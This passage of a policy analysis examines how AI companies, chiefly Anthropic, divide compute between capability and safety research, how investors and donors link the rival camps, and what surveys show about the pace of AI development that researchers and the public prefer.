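Safety research gets a small share of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate for the week of 13–20 July 2026. If R&D took about 70% of Anthropic's compute, safety got about 4% of the total. The estimate is rough because it covers one week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels, but publishing it at least lets others question it.

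### Who should give up chips for safety?

Gan models a company that must divide its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and inference for customers (*i*). Every chip has exactly one use at a time, so the shares add up to one:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

At the baseline shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, the company goes from AI that can do all of its programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI along the way.

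At any moment, the pace of capability research is

φ·√(*x*·*K*)

where *K* is the company's total compute and φ is how productive its current model makes research. Because of the square root, a company needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast. Total compute doubles every six months, and φ rises tenfold over the period as better models help to build their successors.

Suppose the company moves ten percentage points of its compute into safety research. It can take them from capability research or from customers.

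| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Research pace | Top experts surpassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% | Month 18 |
| Ten points from research | 40% | 15% | 45% | 89% | About month 19.3 |
| Ten points from customers | 50% | 15% | 35% | 100% | Month 18 |

When the compute comes out of research's share, research has a fifth less of it. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, so the pace at any given level of capability and total compute falls by about 11%. The company finishes only about five weeks late, because its stock of chips keeps growing and it has more of them when it reaches the later stages.

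When the compute is taken from customers' share, capability research doesn't slow down. Customers lose 22% of their compute but only about 12% of its value, under the model's assumption that they give up the least useful work first.

In both cases, safety research has three times as much compute as before, but the company learns about safety only about 37% faster. Half of its baseline learning comes from activities that need no dedicated compute, such as watching how customers' models behave. The other half grows with the square root of compute, as capability research does.

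A company can therefore do more safety research without slowing frontier research if it serves its customers less. The usual choice between speed and safety omits this option. It also omits a conflict between two accelerationist goals, building better models and spreading existing ones, because a chip that is training the next model can't also serve a hospital using the current one. Anthropic says in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. Someone who wants AI to spread quickly has reason to object to that, even if they don't fear catastrophe.

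The conflict is also less severe when total compute is growing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose a company's compute doubles from 100 units to 200 while safety's share rises from 5% to 15%. Safety then has 30 units instead of five, and everything else has 170 instead of 95, so neither loses chips. But a company in a race compares itself with its rivals, so it will still notice the 20 units it could have used to keep up if safety's share had stayed at 5%.

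### How much safety do the chips buy?

In the main version of Gan's model, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company gives safety a constant share of just under 15% of its compute, all taken from customer services, the probability of catastrophe falls from a baseline of 75% to 58%.

The same sacrifice achieves more if the company makes it early. In the best schedule Gan found with paying customers, safety research gets more than a third of all compute at the start, and its share falls back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Early knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage, and customers lose less at the beginning because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. If the baseline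 probability is 25%, a similar schedule lowers it to 14%.

Whether capability research should also give up chips depends on whether customers can use the chips it frees when it ends. Under the model's assumptions, the company needs no more capability research once AI has surpassed the top experts, which frees half of its chips. If customers can use them immediately, their share jumps to 95%. They then lose a lot from each month of delay, so they do better to give up some compute now and let the company finish on time. But chips built for training may be poorly suited to serving customers. If customers can't use the freed chips, they lose much less from a delay, and the company should slow its capability research as well.

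If customers' share after the finish is above 63.5%, taking extra safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below 63.5%, the reverse is true. Whatever the customer share, taking chips from research has one advantage, because slowing research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage. At the allocation Gan uses for the comparison, a chip taken from research reduces the danger 25% more than a chip taken from customers. Slowing research also lengthens exposure to state risk, the danger that grows with time, but this offsets only part of the benefit.

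The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change. If more than about 64% of the compute starts in capability research, the extra chips for safety should come from that research regardless of what customers could do with them later, because losing a few chips then delays it less. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

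### Where do the probabilities come from?

Gan says plainly that the probabilities of catastrophe follow from assumed risks. The 75% and the judgment that much greater caution could reduce it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. The model therefore shows how much a company could gain by paying for more safety research if that research works about as well as the AI Futures Project thinks, but it can't show that the research works.

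If safety research were only a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would reduce the danger less than taking the same chips from customers, because the extra exposure to danger would matter more than the extra learning. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger instead continues from its level at that point and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe is above 99% both at the baseline shares and with a constant safety share of 14.5%, so moving a tenth of the chips is far too little.

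The square root is another assumption. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, taking ten points from research would slow it by 20% instead of 11%. If the pace depended more weakly on compute, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the slowdown would be about 6%. Gan tests both exponents and gets different answers about who should give up compute.

Gan asks how badly a regulator could do by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. Uncertainty about its productivity makes little difference, but if safety work also advances capability, the best fixed rule leaves the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a regulator who knew about this overlap could achieve. Safety work then causes less delay than expected, so an informed regulator would give it a larger share. Such overlap is realistic, since methods such as RLHF made models more useful as well as more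 obedient.

The most useful result is probably that the delay is small, which doesn't depend on the assumed probabilities. A company with plenty of chips and diminishing returns from them can multiply its safety compute and arrive only slightly later. Competition may still make a delay of a few weeks seem unacceptable. The regulator in the model allows delays of up to 12 months, on the assumption that the nearest rival needs about a year to catch up. A company with a one-month lead would have much less room for delay.

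### Promises of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. *Fortune* then reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

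The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of that year. A fifth of those would be about 21,000, or 1.2% of what OpenAI was using two years later. The amount promised was probably larger, since "secured" may have included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, when compute grows this quickly, a fixed amount soon becomes a tiny share of the total, whereas a pledge of 20% of each year's compute would have grown with it.

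Gan reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI R&D spending to go to safety and ethical use. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because a budget also pays for staff, and ethical use covers more than safety research. But these differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

In Gan's baseline, capability and safety research together have 55% of the chips, so meeting the demand with compute alone would mean giving safety a third of that, or about 18% of all the chips. If the extra 13 points all came from capability research, its pace would fall by about 14%, and the company would surpass the top experts just under two months late. Accelerationists who think delay kills people would count that as a real loss, but the delay is much shorter than the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested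 in 2023. Customers' share of the chips would stay the same.

OpenAI's pledge failed even though the company made it voluntarily and some of its leading scientists wanted to keep it. When safety and product teams draw on the same chips, managers can easily break such a pledge without cancelling a safety programme, by giving the next batch of chips to a product launch and promising the safety team a later one. Anthropic says in its filing that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so even a company that meant to keep a pledge like OpenAI's would need better records to prove that it had.

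### How chips make restraint possible

Governments can use the industry's dependence on chips to regulate it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make compute easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models:

- *Detectability.* Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
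- *Excludability.* A seller can refuse to supply a physical chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can make another.
- *Quantifiability.* People can measure and report computing power.
- *Concentration.* A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, including design, fabrication and the most advanced form of lithography, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

Accelerationists' success has strengthened at least the first of these. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing needed about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A company can't easily hide electricity use on that scale. Epoch AI is a private research group with no authority to inspect anyone, but it was able to make its estimates from company disclosures, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of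 data centres. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from one million to 2.5 million chips, which shows why a regulator would want companies to report their compute directly.

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use these properties, though they don't all agree on which are desirable. Governments could monitor AI development by requiring cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs, or by setting up an international register of AI chips. They could influence what companies build by giving more compute to beneficial projects or changing the overall pace of progress. They could enforce rules by limiting how many chips can connect to one another, building controls into the hardware, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Some of these ideas were already in trials in 2024, while others still needed basic research.

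Renting makes some of this easier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government could require reports from these few cloud providers as well as from their customers, and compare the two. The providers could also cut off a customer that broke the rules. But most of them profit from AI's growth, and some build frontier models themselves, so a regulator would need to check their reports too.

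Sastry and colleagues warn that the same controls on compute could also do great harm by invading privacy, leaking commercial secrets and concentrating power. Andreessen fears the last of these, since a government able to shut down a dangerous training run could also shut down a political opponent's. The safeguards Sastry and colleagues propose include exempting small-scale computing and using controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. The exemption would protect nearly every ordinary user, because the companies of most concern use hundreds of thousands of chips.

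Controls on chips may not work indefinitely, however, because better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Suppose the number of chips needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If it takes 100,000 chips today, it will take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of small firms and universities instead of a few giant companies. Controls can therefore gain time, but they become weaker or more intrusive as the technology improves. Some specialised models are dangerous despite needing little compute. Strict controls also give companies and countries a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own, which is one of the issues in disputes over chip exports.

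A rule aimed only at large final training runs would also miss most of the R&D compute that Denain and Wu describe. Cloud companies can often see whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but automated research makes that distinction less informative. When Claude plans an experiment or writes code for a new model, the chips are doing inference, as they are when it helps a customer write a letter. EconoTimes reports that AI-led research already used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in July 2026.

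Telling safety research from capability research is harder still. Two training runs can use the same number of chips, the same power and similar programs, even if one teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and the other teaches it to solve harder problems. An inspector would have to read the researchers' plans and judge what the results were for. A company with a quota for safety research could count almost any work on reliability toward it.

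Recent commitments don't solve this problem. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with checks by internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee. According to Gan, the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

Chips are therefore more useful for enforcing a limit on the speed of AI development than for enforcing a minimum share for safety research. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and check how many are training a model without knowing why it is being trained. A law reserving a share of chips for safety research would need someone inside the company who understands the research and can report honestly on its purpose.

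## What follows from both sides depending on the same money?

Only a few investors can afford the chips that AI companies need. Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large AI companies, but it has committed to spend more than $530 billion on compute over the next eight to ten years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of its October filing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the total nearer $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages at least $53 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year, which also has to cover staff and other expenses. A company with commitments this large needs to keep growing, whatever its founders think about the danger of AI.

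### Who pays for frontier AI?

Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) puts Anthropic nearer the cautious end of the industry and OpenAI, Meta and Google nearer the accelerationist end. Ownership crosses that division. Google, a competitor of Anthropic, also owns a large part of it, as does Amazon. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, a few weeks after a restructuring that left it with about 27% of OpenAI. The stakes in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and the compute agreements come from Huxiu.

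| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to spend on its compute | Interest in a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | $110 billion | Trains its own models |
| Google | 13.7% | About $114.5 billion | Owns Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Agreed to invest up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion | Part-owner of OpenAI |

These three agreements make up about half of the $530 billion. Some of the money invested in Anthropic therefore returns to its investors as payment for computing. Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic will pay Amazon many times that for computing. The cloud companies also find customers for Anthropic, and sales through their online marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic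 says in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched a rival laboratory, xAI, the same year. Anthropic now reportedly rents compute from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a filing by SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, as the source for the contract.

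Competition sometimes weakens when the same investors own stakes in several competitors. Economists have found that American airlines charged higher fares on routes where the same funds held large stakes in the competing airlines, probably because those funds gained nothing from a price war. By the same logic, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic has little reason to want either to take risks to beat the other. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell computing power to AI laboratories. They can profit whichever laboratory wins, but they would lose sales if all the laboratories slowed down.

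These investors have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the shares held mainly by its business partners carry no ordinary votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz has reservations about the trust because the founders and employees together can overrule it, and because its members seem to him to be good at corporate governance but not specialists in AI safety.

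Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets the directors give up some profit for safety but doesn't force them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that balance.

Anthropic has turned down business on principle. Vox reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon ordered the company to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the Trump administration put the company on a blacklist that bars government contractors from dealing with it. The Pentagon then made a deal with OpenAI. The two companies share a major investor but responded very differently to the same customer. Since the Pentagon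 still got an AI supplier, Anthropic's refusal may have changed little about what the government can do.

### Who pays for AI safety?

Much of the charitable money for AI safety also comes from AI shares, or from people who own them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was among Anthropic's first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was another early investor, and his fortune supports Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who led it at the time, joined OpenAI's board and later married Daniela Amodei, who is now Anthropic's president.

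FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021. FTX collapsed the next year, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's lawyers sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors.

Even the journalism has such connections. Vox discloses that its Future Perfect section is partly funded by a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Vox says its funders have no say over what it publishes. It also discloses that its parent company has a partnership with OpenAI.

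These ties will probably grow stronger. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company went public in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81.3 billion, a record for initial IPO proceeds. If even a small part of the founders' wealth goes to AI safety, it could exceed everything donors have spent on the field so far.

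A safety charity that holds AI shares will have less to spend if a pause lowers their price. Suppose it owns $1 billion of shares and spends 5% of their value each year. If a pause halves the price, its annual budget falls from $50 million to $25 million, just when researchers need funding to make use of the pause. The charity could avoid this by selling its shares early and investing the money elsewhere, which would also give it less reason to hope that AI companies do well.

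None of this proves that donors decide what safety researchers conclude. Tallinn owned part of Anthropic when he signed the pause letter, which applied to Anthropic too. Money may have a subtler effect on which projects get started. A researcher who wants to work with frontier companies has several possible funders, while one who wants to shut them down may have fewer.

Outside evaluators can depend on AI companies without taking their money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, says on its home page that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units they bill by. During METR's latest work at Anthropic, Anthropic offered a METR evaluator a job, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluator declined, and a colleague without that conflict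 checked the work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's secrecy might affect METR's future access.

### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 because they thought Altman was putting speed ahead of safety, and then built frontier models themselves. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, people who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to people who don't. The most capable models are likely to be the most dangerous, so testing the fifth-best model would reveal little about the worst risks. Anthropic can be sure of having the best models to study only if it builds them.

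The bet assumes that Anthropic does more to make the race safer than to speed it up. That looked easier to defend when Anthropic trailed OpenAI. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX. A leading company has more chance to set standards, but its rivals must also hurry to catch up.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to understand and control them. Vox reports that it did so because the federal government favoured acceleration, rival companies had not copied all of Anthropic's precautions, and Anthropic needed looser rules to stay at the frontier.

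The reasoning is consistent with the original bet. If safety depends on Anthropic being at the frontier, a pause that makes it lose that position could make the world less safe. But the reasoning can excuse almost anything, since there will nearly always be a less careful competitor, and Anthropic already had rivals when it made its promise to stop. Such a promise is most useful when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company is most tempted to break it.

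### How much has Anthropic sped up?

The change in policy matters more if AI is already helping to build its successors. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear right answers.

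The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many capability tests. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration is smaller than it looks.

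METR guesses that AI's own contribution explains about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that share. In informal polls, some staff put the speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR gave those answers little weight because the staff had spent little time thinking about them.

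AI systems were not yet doing the most important parts of model training on their own. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capability and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion. Keeping research secrets from rivals may well slow the race, as Anthropic's explanation implies. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so a company that cared only about profit would do the same.

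### A safety warning in a share prospectus

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, a week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement on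 the company's news or policy pages.

METR thinks Anthropic may have been late. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

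Anthropic does not have to stop when it crosses the threshold. Its policy instead calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by people and models, and doing more research on security and alignment. These are real precautions, but the policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

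The same news can worry a safety researcher and please an investor. If AI is doubling the pace of research, people may lose control of the process, and Anthropic may also have better products to sell next year. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Eight days after Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, investors paid more for its shares than it had proposed to charge.

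Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fears about AI. Vox reports that some effective altruists consider the pace at which it develops and releases models reckless, and that Yudkowsky thinks the company will probably get us all killed. Anthropic can't fully answer them by calling its strategy a calculated bet, because it can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe. To defend itself fully, it would have to show that the AI race would be at least as dangerous without it.

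### Do safety rules protect big companies?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that AI was "a real and mysterious creature" and that he was afraid of it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *regulatory capture*, a company bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Andreessen had already made this complaint about bootleggers, but Sacks was making it as a government official. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

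Capture might work through the fixed cost of complying with safety rules. If tests, audits and paperwork cost every AI company $10 million a year, Anthropic, which took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half. Accelerationists add that talk of extinction gives the large laboratories an excuse to keep their models secret instead of letting others build on them.

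Clark replied that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views and that it wanted a single federal standard. A week later, Amodei pointed out in a statement that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. Anthropic's main answer is to exempt smaller developers. By Frazier's account, the California and New York safety laws, both of which Anthropic helped to write, mostly apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. At that threshold, the hypothetical $10 million cost would be 2% of revenue rather than half.

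Frazier reports that start-ups dispute whether the exemptions really spare them, and he worries that expensive or vague safety standards could still favour established companies. An exempt start-up can still be affected indirectly, for instance if its supplier raises prices or a large customer demands the same paperwork from every vendor.

At the frontier, though, compliance costs are a small obstacle compared with the cost of chips. A start-up that can't raise tens of billions of dollars won't compete with Anthropic even if compliance is free. The charge of regulatory capture is much stronger against limits on open-weight models, because a company selling access to its own models would like to see free competitors such as Kimi K3.1 Pro banned. Disclosure rules for the largest developers do little to stop such competitors.

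A company's motive doesn't settle whether a rule is good. Anthropic already does much of what the state laws require, so complying costs it little, while its rivals must take on similar expenses. That gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, but a sincere safety advocate would want the same thing, since otherwise the careful company pays for precautions that its competitors avoid. People who accuse Anthropic of self-interest have interests too. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and in many start-ups that would benefit from lighter rules, and Vox complains that accelerationists rarely acknowledge how well their principles match their investments.

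### Money in politics

Some of these investors are also spending money on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour pre-emption, a federal law overriding state AI rules. Accelerationists had put $100 million into it by early March 2026, according to Vox. Its main donors included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. Anthropic had given $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more regulation.

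Companies and people with overlapping backers were paying to defeat each other's candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two camps are faking their opposition for the same investors. Still, Anthropic's revenue was more than $50 million a day at the start of 2026, so its donation equaled about nine hours' worth. A donation that size shows which side a company prefers, but not how much it would sacrifice for that side.

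### When different aims lead to the same conduct

Anthropic and OpenAI both train stronger models as fast as they can afford to. A small game shows how they could do this even if they wanted different things.

A safety-minded laboratory and an acceleration-minded one each choose to go slow or fast. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), and the table lists the safety-minded laboratory's ranking first.

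| | Acceleration-minded lab goes slow | Acceleration-minded lab goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-minded lab goes slow** | 3, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Safety-minded lab goes fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |

The acceleration-minded laboratory goes fast whatever the other does, because going fast gets it 3 instead of 1, or 2 instead of 0. The safety-minded laboratory would rather go slow if its rival did, because it would get 3 instead of 2. But it can see that its rival will go fast, so it goes fast too and gets 1 instead of 0. Since both race, an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching their research.

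If a government offers a binding agreement that makes both laboratories go slow, the safety-minded one signs because its outcome improves from 1 to 3. The acceleration-minded one refuses because its outcome would fall from 2 to 1. Their responses to a binding rule therefore reveal a difference that can't be seen in their conduct.

A safety-minded laboratory may race even against another just like it. Suppose it ranks the outcomes 3 if both go slow, 2 if only it goes fast, 1 if both go fast and 0 if only it goes slow. If we treat these ranks as measures of how much it values each outcome, and it thinks the other will go slow with probability *p*, then going slow is worth 3*p* on average and going fast is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Going slow is better only if *p* is more than one half, so two laboratories that both want to slow down will race if each thinks the other will probably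 go fast.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a slightly different situation, the prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory's first choice is to go fast alone, its second is for both to go slow, its third is for both to go fast, and its last is to go slow alone. It will cheat on an unenforced agreement even if it trusts its rival, but it will sign a binding one. So signing does not prove that a company cares about safety. It might only want to save the money a race would take, much as two shops might welcome a law that closes both on Sundays.

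A company also risks little by supporting a binding rule that has no chance of passing. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI, and that Altman later told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. His company, OpenAI, is usually the one associated with acceleration, so either its priorities have changed or general statements don't reveal them. Companies' positions on particular bills, with costs and penalties attached, are better evidence. Anthropic's support for the California and New York laws is some evidence of this kind, but those laws require disclosure, safety plans and reviews, and don't require anyone to slow down.

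Dependence on investors could also change the payoffs in the game. Suppose a joint slowdown would lower share prices, and that this would reduce the safety-minded laboratory's payoff by *c* points. Its payoff when both go slow is then 3 − *c*.

- If *c* is less than 1, the laboratory still prefers to go slow whenever its rival does.
- If *c* is between 1 and 2, going fast alone becomes its favourite outcome. It is now in a prisoner's dilemma, and will slow down only under a binding agreement.
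- If *c* is between 2 and 3, it would rather both went fast than both went slow. Its ranking is now the same as the acceleration-minded laboratory's, and it refuses the agreement.

A company with a fast rival moves fast in all three cases. Investors could therefore make a safety-minded company accelerationist without visibly changing its research.

Nobody knows how large *c* is for Anthropic. A joint pause in training would cost it less than pausing alone, because no rival could take its customers by releasing a better model, and it could use its research chips to serve more customers. But investors have valued the company at $1.5 trillion, more than 20 times its current yearly revenue, so they are paying mostly for growth they expect stronger models to bring. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on the AI boom, so ordinary savers and the politicians they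 elect also have a reason to fear a slowdown.

Anthropic's founders still control most of the ordinary votes, so they could choose to accept a large loss. If the company did put investors' interests first, it might keep publishing warnings about AI, because they cost it little money. The change would more likely appear in its lobbying, where it might begin to oppose or weaken the specific rules that would slow it down.

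## Do opinions and alliances fall into two camps?

Opinions and alliances in AI policy mostly do not fall into a safety camp and a speed camp, which makes Anthropic's lobbying harder to interpret. If everyone wanted either safety or speed, few people would hold views outside the two camps, and the same allies would appear together on every issue. Surveys and recent American policy fights mostly contradict both predictions, although the labels have begun to influence which side people take.

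### What pace do AI researchers want?

In autumn 2023, about six months after the pause letter, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future".

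| Preferred pace | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 80% of the researchers chose one of the three middle answers. If the field had split into two hostile camps, most answers would be near the ends of the scale. Nearly as many researchers wanted slower progress (35%) as wanted faster progress (38%).

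Researchers agreed much more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more. If both results hold for the whole field, at least 35% of researchers wanted this without slower progress. At least 8% wanted both more safety research and faster progress, because the 70% who wanted the first and the 38% who wanted the second add up to 108%. The real overlap is probably larger, and would be about 27% if the two answers were unrelated.

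Optimists and pessimists were hard to separate too. About 68% of the researchers thought that AI better than people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and their views may have changed in the three years since. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, which removes the fear of falling behind a rival. A researcher could welcome a slowdown on those terms and still oppose one that applied only to American companies. The survey therefore measures the pace researchers would like worldwide, and we can't infer from it how many would support a particular law.

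### What pace does the public want?

Americans in general are much more worried about speed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey on whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results of a similar question asked in September. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures from a January Fox News poll, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the sample.

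| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", and 16% did, which probably explains why fewer of them called the pace about right. YouGov (2026) got an even more lopsided result in May, when 71% said AI was moving too fast and 2% said too slowly.

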